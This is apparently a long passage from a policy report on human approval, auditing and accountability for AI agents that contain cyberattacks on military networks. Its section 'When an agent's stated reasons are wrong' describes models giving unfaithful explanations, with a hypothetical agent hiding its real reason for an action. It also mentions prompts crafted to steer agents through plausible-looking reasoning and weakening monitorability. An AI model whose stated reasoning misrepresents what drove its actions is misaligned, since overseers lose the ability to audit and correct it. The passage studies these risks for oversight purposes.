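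The approver also needs information, especially information that the AI lacks. In tests for *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent recognised 97.1 per cent of real attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of false alarms. Experienced analysts working under time pressure typically recognise 85–90 per cent and dismiss 70–80 per cent, although the comparison is rough because these figures come from operational data, not the same test cases. Still, an analyst is unlikely to improve much on the agent by reading the same logs, but can improve on it a great deal by knowing, for example, that a technician is replacing the radar server's disk tonight.

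Approvers need enough skill to judge a case without the AI. Analysts who stop investigating alerts themselves may lose that skill, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the tool. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that these models help junior staff most. A headquarters' newest analyst is therefore probably the wrong person to check an AI assistant alone at night.

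Finally, the approver must have the authority to refuse without first finding a superior, and must not be penalised for using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists authority and willingness separately. Someone with permission to intervene may still hold back for fear of the consequences. Managers can create that fear by accident if they rank analysts by alerts closed per shift and the software requires a written reason only for refusals, because approving is then quicker and safer for the analyst. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason for agreement too, and ensuring that overriding the machine does not harm the analyst's career.

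### Why most alerts are false

Even a skilled analyst with full authority struggles when nearly every alert is false. Such a high share of false alerts is normal when attacks are rare, as in the example of the 10,000 logins. A larger network illustrates how much time analysts spend reading these alerts.

Suppose a network produces 100,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are real attacks. A detection tool catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. The day's alerts are then:

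- real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- total: about 110
- share that are real: 9.9 ÷ 109.9 ≈ 9 per cent
- reading time at five minutes each: about 550 minutes, or just over nine hours

The tool wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand, yet about ten of every eleven alerts are false because attacks are rare. Judging an alert by the tool's accuracy while ignoring that rarity is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor in an intrusion detection system's performance. Even if the tool detected every attack, only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 20 alerts, half of them real, which would take under two hours to read.

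Nine hours is more than one analyst's shift. A centre that works around the clock can divide the load among three shifts, but alerts do not arrive evenly. If 30 arrive together during an attack, a lone analyst will not reach the last one for nearly two and a half hours.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed four years of alerts from one security operations centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 per cent were connected to a true attack. Reading 24,000 alerts at five minutes each would take 2,000 hours, a day's work for 250 people. In 49 per cent of the alerts, the detection rule had matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Better pattern matching alone would not remove these alerts, because somebody has to know the explanation.

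*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect people's judgement. Fifty-two volunteers at an American university played junior analysts and judged alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86 per cent were false for the other. Both groups caught most of the real attacks, with medians of 83 and 86 per cent. But the group with more false alarms took about 40 per cent longer, and typically only a third of the alerts its members escalated were real, compared with four-fifths in the other group.

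One volunteer in the group with more false alarms explained that they had escalated many doubtful cases so that no threat would go unnoticed. That is sensible when escalating means asking a colleague to look, but if it means isolating a computer, most of the isolated computers will be healthy. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the steady detection rate may not hold for the last hour of a night shift. The experiment's background review also cites research finding that operators who cannot check alarms tend to save time by obeying all of them or ignoring all of them.

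In the longer term, repeated false alarms wear people out and make them more likely to overlook a genuine one, an effect security staff call alert fatigue. Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed nevertheless wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This is reasonable for a single alert, but it assumes that people have time to check. If the false alarm rate in the example rose to 1 per cent, the network would produce about 1,010 alerts a day, which would take 84 hours to read.

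### What analysts do with AI advice

Alert fatigue can make analysts trust a tool too little, while automation bias makes them trust it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, an analyst might isolate a healthy server on the tool's advice, or leave an intruder on the network because the tool raised no alert.

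The best evidence on professional analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which a Microsoft researcher tested Microsoft's own product. In the trial, 167 analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the ones it called malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 received the emails in the AI's order without knowing that an AI was involved.

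Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, one "malicious" and one "harmless". Bono told the analysts who could see the verdicts that 80 per cent of the "malicious" ones and 95 per cent of the "harmless" ones were correct.

| Email | AI's verdict | Analysts who were wrong, with AI | Analysts who were wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless (correct) | 14% | 35% |
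| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the AI label an attack as harmless missed it nearly three times as often as those who worked alone. The test design may explain part of the gap, because analysts with AI always saw the mislabelled attack among the last 20 emails, surrounded by harmless ones, while the control group saw the emails in random order.

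Analysts accepted the AI's false "malicious" verdicts 54 per cent of the time and made the same mistake 48 per cent of the time without AI. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp the verdicts, because the difference is not statistically significant. That is a fair conclusion about bias, but the error rates are less reassuring about human approval. The emails were hard to judge, and human approval is a weak check on AI when people find the cases hard themselves.

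At these rates, if the AI requested approval to isolate a computer after each of the 110 alerts, the analysts would approve about 9 of the 10 real cases and 54 of the 100 false ones. About 14 per cent of the isolations would be correct, compared with 9 per cent if nobody checked. This rough estimate is pessimistic, because analysts who saw ten false alarms for every attack would probably refuse more often than people who expected the AI to be right four times in five.

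Bono recommends that analysts review only the emails that the AI flags as malicious, since they seldom overturn its "harmless" verdicts. This arrangement accounted for most of the time saved in the trial. On a military network, nobody would then look at an attack the AI had labelled harmless, so an owner who adopts the arrangement should have someone check a random sample of the cases labelled harmless without seeing the AI's verdict.

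The field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) follows six experienced analysts at a university's security operations centre, who used an AI assistant on 108 alerts over about three months. The assistant could look things up but not change anything on the network. Analysts deleted its recommended action in 34 cases, including 10 of the 30 in which it had called the activity malicious, though in two of those ten somebody had already taken the action. They were clearly not approving everything, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right. Nobody checked them independently, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant.

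The analysts' local knowledge explains many of the disagreements. In 15 cases the assistant was unsure about a type of connection that can hide an attacker's traffic, and the analysts closed the alerts as harmless because students at the university often set up such connections. The assistant also once invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered only by asking where the address had come from.

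People without professional experience can gain more from AI advice, but they also make mistakes by following it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people with computing backgrounds to classify network records as normal traffic or intrusions, first alone and then with an assistant based on GPT-4. The share of intrusions they caught rose from 59 to 75 per cent. Good advice led participants to correct a mistake in 14 cases, but they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 5 and ignored good advice in 6. Each participant judged only two records with the AI, always after the unaided ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a parallel phishing test, 34 people were more likely to follow the AI when it sounded certain.

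The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported larger benefits in a study of more than 140 participants, run with Dropzone AI, which sells such tools. Analysts with AI were 22–29 per cent more accurate and 45–61 per cent faster. An overall average can also hide what happens in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases where approval matters.

None of these studies had a person approve or refuse an action that an AI was about to take on a live network. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little evidence on how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI. As a rough comparison from medicine, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors among 40 clinicians who used AI to read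 knee scans, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

### Military evidence is thinner still

Military research on human-machine teams does little to fill this gap. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models a planner and an AI that jointly assess a cyberattack on an enemy's air defence servers, which could also cut off hospitals and ship traffic control. Its equations track trust, workload, shared understanding and the AI's authority during an hour of planning. For the first 30 minutes, the planner and the AI learn from each other, and the AI is cautiously given more authority. Trust then collapses too quickly for the oversight process to reduce that authority step by step, and the AI loses its authority abruptly.

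The simulation involved no people, so the collapse follows from the equations that Maathuis and Cools chose. One of those equations is doubtful because it reduces the planner's workload when the AI has less authority, although on a real shift somebody would have to take over the AI's work. The simulation is still a useful prompt for an exercise, because approvers who stop trusting a tool in the middle of an attack will have far more to do.

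Maathuis and Cools also describe an experiment in which people and robots learned to work together on search and rescue. The training improved people's understanding of the robots but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Teaching analysts how a tool works may likewise be worthwhile without making them better at catching its mistakes.

### Green's and Elish's objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed about 40 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of showing that the system works. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence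 that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

This objection would apply directly to a cyber defence tool that an army buys on the assurance that "a human approves every action" if nobody has measured how many of the tool's mistakes the human catches. Military networks are too secret for full public review, but reviewers from outside the project could examine the evidence.

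Cyber defence gives less reason for pessimism than the government decisions Green wrote about. Those decisions can do injustice to people, and the right one may never be clear. In cyber defence, an investigator can usually establish whether somebody broke into a laptop, so a centre can measure its analysts' mistakes and correct them. The feedback can be slow, though, and Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack took 53 days on average.

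Removing the human reviewer also has drawbacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates 73 attack cases. When a human reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 cases in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the AI isolated machines and closed alerts by itself whenever it was confident enough, they contained only 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes. The AI closed some real attacks as harmless, and 2 of its 16 actions a day affected innocent users or machines. The reviewers were also simulated, so the figures depend on what the designers assumed about them. Green's proposal would still allow a reviewer, provided that the owner first tests what the reviewer adds.

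In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system at the operator's expense. Elish draws on several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them.

Suppose an analyst approves the isolation of the drone defence server at three in the morning, after 60 other alerts, and a drone gets through. The log shows the analyst's name and the time of the click. It probably does not show that a manager had cut the night shift from two analysts to one, or that the supplier had set the tool to request approval in every doubtful case. That setting suits the supplier, because the tool's mistakes look like the customer's once an analyst has approved them.

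Someone still has to answer for the action, and people may take more care when they know they will have to. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees offer some support for this: they listed a weaker sense of personal accountability among the causes of over-reliance on AI. Elish's objection is compatible with accountability if people are held responsible for what they control. The officer who sets the roster can answer for the workload, the manager who sets the alert threshold for the number of false alarms, and the analyst for how well they read the evidence they had. Legal responsibility after harm is a separate question and depends heavily on the records.

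### Measures with some evidence behind them

The most useful measure before approval is to send people fewer false alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that some kinds of detection rule cause much more work than others, including rules that raise the same alert repeatedly and rules that do not separate successful attacks from failed ones. A security operations centre that applied better design principles reduced its workload while still covering the same threats.

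A fixed procedure for investigating alerts also helps. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, cite their earlier finding that junior analysts who followed a set order of questions raised their odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167 per cent. An analyst who was right 70 per cent of the time would then be right about 86 per cent of the time. The questions begin with whether the alert is relevant to the network, then cover related alerts, the machine's normal behaviour, and evidence of the attack itself.

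The software should show evidence that the approver can check quickly. Analysts at the university refused to rely on the assistant's written summaries of its searches, even accurate ones. They used the assistant much more after the designers added screenshots of the original pages. Only three of the 108 cases came before the change, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the screenshots affected the analysts' judgement. But it fits the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, in which explanations can increase over-reliance and reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For a blocked account, the two login records are probably more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the AI flagged the activity.

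Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance in experiments outside cyber defence. Reviewers must then read every case in full, so this method suits the few requests that concern operational servers better than the many that concern laptops.

*Seeded test alerts* are false requests or simulated attacks that a supervisor mixes in with the real ones. Kersten and colleagues showed that this is feasible in a working centre by replaying recorded attack traffic into its sensors, with the times and addresses changed, without attacking any real machine. They mixed the 22 resulting alerts with 178 ordinary ones. The false alarm experiment used a simpler version, in which two alerts contained instructions on which answer to select, and one volunteer failed the check. Both studies show that supervisors can use seeded alerts to measure attention, but there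 is less evidence that the alerts keep people attentive.

Three planted false requests are enough to expose an analyst who approves everything. Someone who catches 80 per cent of false requests would approve all three less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The tests should also include realistic attacks that the AI has labelled harmless, since Bono's analysts did worst on those relative to colleagues without AI. The system must block any approved test request before it isolates a working server.

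Second reviewers are common practice, but the evidence for them comes mostly from practitioners. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees said that at least two people must agree before the centre releases a new response procedure. The benefit depends on what the second person sees. In Bono's trial, 46 per cent of analysts missed an attack after the AI had called it harmless. If two such analysts made their mistakes independently, about 21 per cent of these attacks would get past both. If the second did not see the AI's verdict and missed only 17 per cent, like the control group, about 8 per cent would get past both. Two people who read the same misleading summary are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the second reviewer should start from the raw evidence.

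*Limits on alerts per person* can be estimated from how fast an analyst reads them, though no experiment has established the right number for approving containment. At 12 an hour, an analyst could read 96 alerts in eight hours without a break or any other work. A limit of 40 or 50 a shift would be more realistic. The owner must also decide beforehand what happens to requests above the limit, because without spare staff a limit only makes the queue longer. The system could call in another analyst or apply a fallback the commander has already authorised.

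### Signs that approval has become routine

A manager told Thurner and colleagues that staff check a tool less once they find that it usually works: "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They then skip it again, and the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Each stage leaves traces in the records, so an auditor can detect the change.

| What to examine | Warning sign |
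|---|---|
| Time between opening and approving a request | Much shorter than a competent analyst needs to read the evidence |
| Evidence opened before approval | Approvals with the logs or screenshots unopened |
| Seeded test alerts | A low or falling share caught, especially late in a shift |
| Refusals | Far fewer than the AI's measured errors |
| The AI's "harmless" verdicts | Nobody ever overturns one, although later investigations find missed attacks |
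| Written reasons | The same phrase copied from case to case |
| Queue length | Approvals speed up as the queue grows |
| Practice without the AI | No recent results, or falling accuracy |
| Stopping the tool | No recorded drill, or nobody on the shift with the rights to do it |

Refusals are the easiest of these to count, but the count is easy to misread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. But a plausible refusal rate can also mislead. Suppose that 20 per cent of the AI's requests are wrong, and that analysts refuse 46 per cent of the wrong ones and 12 per cent of the right ones, as Bono's did with "malicious" verdicts. They would refuse (0.2 × 0.46) + (0.8 × 0.12), or about 19 per cent of all requests. This nearly matches the AI's error rate, although the analysts would be approving more than half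 of its wrong requests. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the refused requests were the wrong ones, which requires seeded alerts or a sample of fully investigated cases.

A very low refusal rate is easier to interpret. If 300 of the 1,500 requests in a month's log later proved wrong and the analysts refused only 15, they caught at most 5 per cent of the AI's mistakes. The auditor should look at that month's duty roster, queue and performance targets before interviewing the analysts, because anyone working under the same conditions might have approved the same requests.

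## Recording and explaining decisions

Every check on human approval depends on records, because an auditor cannot count refusals or missed attacks that nobody wrote down. NATO's principle of explainability and traceability contains two separate requirements. Traceability means being able to reconstruct what a system did, on what data and with whose permission, and a competent engineering team can provide it today. Explaining why the system did it is harder, and for AI agents it is still partly a research problem.

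### Who needs to see what

The operator, here the analyst on shift, has a few minutes and needs the evidence for one case, such as the two login records or the file that set off the alarm. The screen can show almost all of this, except intelligence above the analyst's clearance. The tool should at least indicate when such intelligence contributed to its verdict, or the analyst will judge the verdict without knowing that its main support is missing.

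For a commander deciding whether a tool should keep its permission to act, the useful figures are how often it acted last week, how many of those actions were wrong, and how long the operation went without each affected machine. Login records are of little use for this decision. Totals are not enough, because one mistake on a radar server can matter more than fifty on laptops.

Another Ally mostly needs to know about effects on its own systems. If a tool closed the gateway that carries its radar picture, the Ally should learn within minutes when the picture will return, and within days what caused the closure. The state using the tool can usually share signs of the attack too, which help the Ally search its own networks. But passing on intelligence from a third state may require that state's consent, and few governments will want to describe their unpatched weaknesses to 31 others.

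Parliaments and the public have to judge whether the rules are sensible and whether anyone follows them. A defence committee that meets in private can read full assessments and accounts of serious incidents. The public can see the rules, yearly totals and reports on failures that engineers have fixed, but not the log.

### Reconstructing one isolation

In its advice on AI agents in cyber defence, ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends logging both actions and outcomes. The difference matters because a tool can send a command to isolate a laptop that the network never carries out. A complete record of one isolation might look like this, using the earlier example of a permission to isolate up to ten staff laptops an hour:

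| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 2 December 2026, 02:14 universal time |
| Input data | Alert 48213; 20 minutes of activity records from laptop L-0417, saved with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |
| Model version | Detector 4.2; language model build of 3 November, with its settings |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 12; no request from an analyst |
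| Tools called | 02:13:41 login history; 02:13:52 malware database; 02:14:07 isolation command |
| Confidence | 93 per cent; 34 per cent of earlier alerts of this type were real |
| Authorisation | Permission 7, category "remote-access tools", signed by the headquarters commander, valid to 14 January; third isolation this hour |
| Outcome | Network equipment confirmed the disconnection at 02:14:09 |
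| Notification | Duty analyst opened the notice at 02:19 |
| Reversal | Duty analyst reconnected the laptop at 02:41; IT support had installed the program |

An investigator can work through this record the next morning. The laptop was on the permitted list, the permission covered the category, and the tool had not reached its hourly limit, so the tool stayed within its authority. The 34 per cent chance that such an alert is real was far above the 1 per cent threshold calculated earlier for a laptop. Isolating the machine was therefore reasonable, although the laptop turned out to be healthy.

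The malware database had matched the program correctly, since IT support uses the same kind of remote-access tool that intruders do. The category was too broad, and neither the model nor the analyst needs correcting. The officer who wrote the permission can narrow it, or IT support can supply a list of planned installations.

Without the track record of 34 per cent, the 93 per cent confidence would suggest that the tool was nearly certain. The saved input and the model version are needed to run the case again after the supplier's next update. Even then, a language model may answer the same input differently, so the log should also keep its full output.

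The software that carries out commands should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. Otherwise the only record of an agent's mistake would be the agent's own account. The owner also has to decide how long to keep the records, which contain details of what staff did on their computers. Yang and colleagues found that investigations took 53 days on average, so a log that expires after 30 days would often disappear before anyone needed it.

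Buyers may soon be able to cite a common format for AI logs. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* sets out requirements for logging events in AI systems and an information model to support them. ISO has listed it as in the final steps of production. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this standard and a European counterpart both serve Article 12 of the AI Act, the record-keeping rule for high-risk systems. Neither standard was final in June 2026. Article 12 does not cover military networks, but an army can write the ISO standard into a contract.

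### What explanation methods deliver

A typical machine-learning detector takes in numbers, such as how long a connection lasted and how much data it carried, and returns a verdict. Most explanation methods give each input a score for how far it pushed the verdict one way or the other. Four are common:

- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the connection, collects the detector's verdict on each, and fits a simple formula to the results.
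- SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and credits each input with what it adds across many combinations.
- Integrated Gradients moves in steps from a neutral baseline to the real connection and adds up each input's influence along the way.
- DeepLIFT compares the real connection with a reference one and traces the difference in verdict back to differences in the inputs.

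*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods for explaining a model's decisions on real alerts from the security centre of Tallinn University of Technology. The researchers trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, using 10,000 of each, and asked the centre's analysts to name the five features that matter most. DeepLIFT performed best, and the features the methods ranked highest closely matched the analysts' choices.

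That result is encouraging, but agreement with analysts is a limited test. People labelled the training data, so a network trained on those labels would be expected to rely on similar features. A close match makes an explanation plausible to the analysts, but it doesn't show whether the network would detect an attack they would miss.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, November 2026) reports a problem in how these methods test a detector. LIME's altered copies can describe traffic that cannot exist, such as a connection whose average packet is larger than its largest one. The detector still classifies this traffic, and the result affects the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues built versions of the four methods that follow the rules of network traffic and compared them with the standard ones on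 four public datasets.

In six of twelve comparisons, standard LIME named the same top features on every run. The corrected version's runs overlapped by only 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perfect consistency depended on how standard LIME generated its altered copies of the input, so consistency is weak evidence that a supplier's explanations are good.

The methods also disagreed. The average correlation between two rankings of the same inputs was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some of this disagreement came from comparing different detectors, but when LIME and SHAP explained the same neural network on one dataset, the correlation was −0.14. An analyst who switched methods could therefore see a different reason for the same alert, so the log should record which method and settings produced each explanation.

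Explanations that point to events may help analysts more than scores do. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alarms from a detector that works on provenance records, which trace how programs, files and connections on a computer affected one another. It picks out the links that caused the alarm. Removing those links cut the detector's probability of an anomaly by 0.82, while keeping only those links changed it by 0.15. The links therefore accounted for most of the verdict, and an analyst can check each one against the machine.

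In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart and colleagues from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB describe a scenario in which an AI cannot decide whether a boat is military or civilian. A heat map over the image shows that the AI has treated a fishing boat's harpoon as a military feature, which an officer can quickly dismiss. Anneken and colleagues still expect such methods to help "only to a certain level". Many military systems combine several layers, and people would need an explanation of each layer and of how they work together. A cyber tool that passes a detector's score to a language model, which then applies a commander's permission, is hard to explain for the same reason.

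### When an agent's stated reasons are wrong

AI agents built on language models can explain their decisions in sentences, which most people find easier to read than scores. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An auditor may too readily accept this text as the explanation.

A model's explanation of its decision can be fluent and still wrong. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models biased by a feature of a question will justify their answers without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports both findings and describes the evidence of unfaithful reasoning as extensive. An AI security agent might therefore isolate a laptop because the alert's title contained the word "critical", but write a plausible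 explanation that cites an unusual login instead.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that researchers have found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models in their accounts of their own reasoning, though that comparison used only one kind of hint on one set of exam-style questions. Faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, so a laboratory figure is weak evidence of how faithful a particular agent on a headquarters network will be.

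An owner can test an agent's stated reasons directly. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor identified as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. Suppose an agent's stated reason for isolating a laptop is that the user logged in at three in the morning. An investigator loads the saved input, changes the login to ten in the morning and runs the case 20 times. If the agent still isolates the laptop in 19 runs, the login time was not decisive. The investigator should then stop relying on the stated reason, although the test would not reveal the real one. The test is possible only if the original input was saved in the log and the supplier can still run the same version of the model.

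*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker could craft a prompt that leads an agent to a chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent. It also notes that organisations increasingly use agents' written reasoning as an audit log, and that such an audit is unsound if the text does not reflect the computation behind it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and tracks the properties that let people catch an agent doing something wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitoring as examining a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence". For a containment tool, this means keeping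 the chain of thought as evidence but using the tool calls and network records to establish what happened.

### Whether explanations cost performance

Kalakoti and colleagues suggest that security experts may not have to give up detection performance to get explanations. Methods such as DeepLIFT run after the detector has produced its result, so they do not change its detection rate. Suppliers sometimes say that an army must choose between the best detector and one it understands. This claim has some basis, since people can read a short list of rules but not a neural network.

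Explaining alerts takes computing time. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, their version of DeepLIFT took about 7 milliseconds per explanation and their version of LIME about 1.7 seconds. At those speeds, explaining all 134,000 alerts from the busiest day at the centre that Yang and colleagues studied would take about 15 minutes of computing with DeepLIFT and 63 hours with LIME. An owner can avoid most of this by explaining only the alerts that reach a person.

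El-Mahmoud and colleagues also used explanations to simplify detectors. They ranked the inputs by importance and discarded the least useful. Using one ranking, they removed 85 per cent of the inputs and lost a median of 0.7 points out of 100 on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. A detector with far fewer inputs is easier to explain. But when attacks are rare, even a slightly higher false alarm rate can add many false alerts, so the owner should test a simplified detector on the real mix of traffic before accepting it.

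The trade-off between capability and explainability may become real for agents if the strongest models turn out to be the ones whose reasoning is hardest to follow. Even then, an owner can log what the agent received, which tools it called and what happened. This logging does not make the agent less capable, so a supplier cannot use the trade-off as a reason to refuse it.

### Following responsibility through five parties

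An investigator can learn from a complete log who did what, but not necessarily who should be held responsible. Responsibility is hardest to assign when several states and a company share one decision. In a hypothetical case, an AI isolates a healthy Estonian server that feeds radar tracks to a NATO operation's counter-drone system, and a drone gets through.

| Party | What it did | Where responsibility slipped |
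|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Updated the model on Monday | Described the change as minor |
| NATO agency running the tool | Installed the update and tested it on office laptops | Assumed that Estonia would test its own servers |
| Estonia, which owns the server | Had agreed that the tool could isolate it for up to an hour | Assumed that the agency had tested the tool on servers |
| Commander of the operation | Had signed the permission a month earlier | Never heard about the update |
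| Analyst on shift | Saw the notice and waited 40 minutes | Thought that only Estonia could reconnect the server |

Each party can defend its own step. The analyst's delay is the easiest to see in the log, so the analyst could easily be made what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The more serious failures happened earlier, when the parties handed work over without confirming who would do what.

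NATO's wording allows either NATO or national verification, so each body can assume that the other did it. The doctrine that commanders remain responsible for what they delegate works within a military chain of command, but suppliers are outside that chain, and the agency that runs the network may be too.

Anneken and colleagues summarise Taddeo's principles for non-lethal uses of military AI, including countering cyber threats. The principles call for protocols that attribute responsibility, and for traceability from development through deployment, so that someone can identify a breach and the person responsible. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint Five Eyes guidance, lists accountability as one of five kinds of risk from AI agents. Mondaq's summary of the guidance adds that opaque, autonomous decisions can complicate monitoring and auditing.

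In the Estonian case, a few written confirmations would have closed the gaps. The supplier would state which behaviours an update changes, and the agency would list the kinds of machine on which it had tested the update. Estonia would give written confirmation for its own servers. The permission would lapse whenever the model changed, until the commander renewed it. It would also name the person who could reconnect the server without asking anyone.

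The parties also need to agree beforehand how to combine their records. The supplier may hold the model's internal data, the agency the tool's log, and Estonia the server's log, possibly at different classification levels and with clocks that differ by a few seconds. An agreement to exchange the relevant extracts within, say, 48 hours is much easier to negotiate before a drone gets through than afterwards.

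### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest recent case of automated defensive software doing harm involved Falcon, made by the American company CrowdStrike. Falcon watches for intruders on customers' computers and can block malicious programs. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent it a file describing a new kind of suspicious activity, and computers around the world crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault precisely. The template for such files had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked for a 21st value. The new file required one, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its data. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, this crashed the whole computer. The software that checks files before release also expected 21 values, so it passed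 the new file, and CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages. Falcon also uses AI, but CrowdStrike calls these files "separate and distinct" from its AI.

The CrowdStrike crash hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024). It disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Gizmodo gives an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the 500 largest American companies. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

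CrowdStrike accepted public responsibility quickly. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) opens with "We apologize unreservedly", and the full analysis appeared 18 days after the crash. The company's shares fell 32 per cent in 11 days. Responsibility in court has been much slower to settle:

- A federal judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025 because the US Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. In September 2026, a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take up the case, as Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, reported.
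- The same judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026. He found two questionable statements about meeting federal security requirements, including the Defense Department's, but no strong sign of intent to defraud, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).
- Delta is suing for more than $500 million in losses, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta. A Georgia judge let the airline try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

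The dismissed suits failed over who could sue and on what grounds, so neither ruling excused the update itself. In a case that deals more directly with the update, Delta argues that testing the file on a single computer would have exposed the error. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer put its liability at less than $10 million, under 2 per cent of the airline's estimate, and asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster. Both arguments may be partly right, because the supplier caused the crash and each customer's own systems affected how long it lasted.

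United's insurance claim for its CrowdStrike losses is also unresolved. The insurer told a court that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

CrowdStrike could name the file, the field and the missing check behind the failure, yet its dispute with Delta over who should pay was still open almost two years later. If an AI model wrongly isolated thousands of machines, the exact cause would probably be harder to identify. Customers also had little control over when CrowdStrike's files arrived, though the company has since let them choose where and when to install such updates. A network owner, military or otherwise, can fairly be held responsible for an update only if it could have refused or delayed it.

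### Secrecy and what could be published

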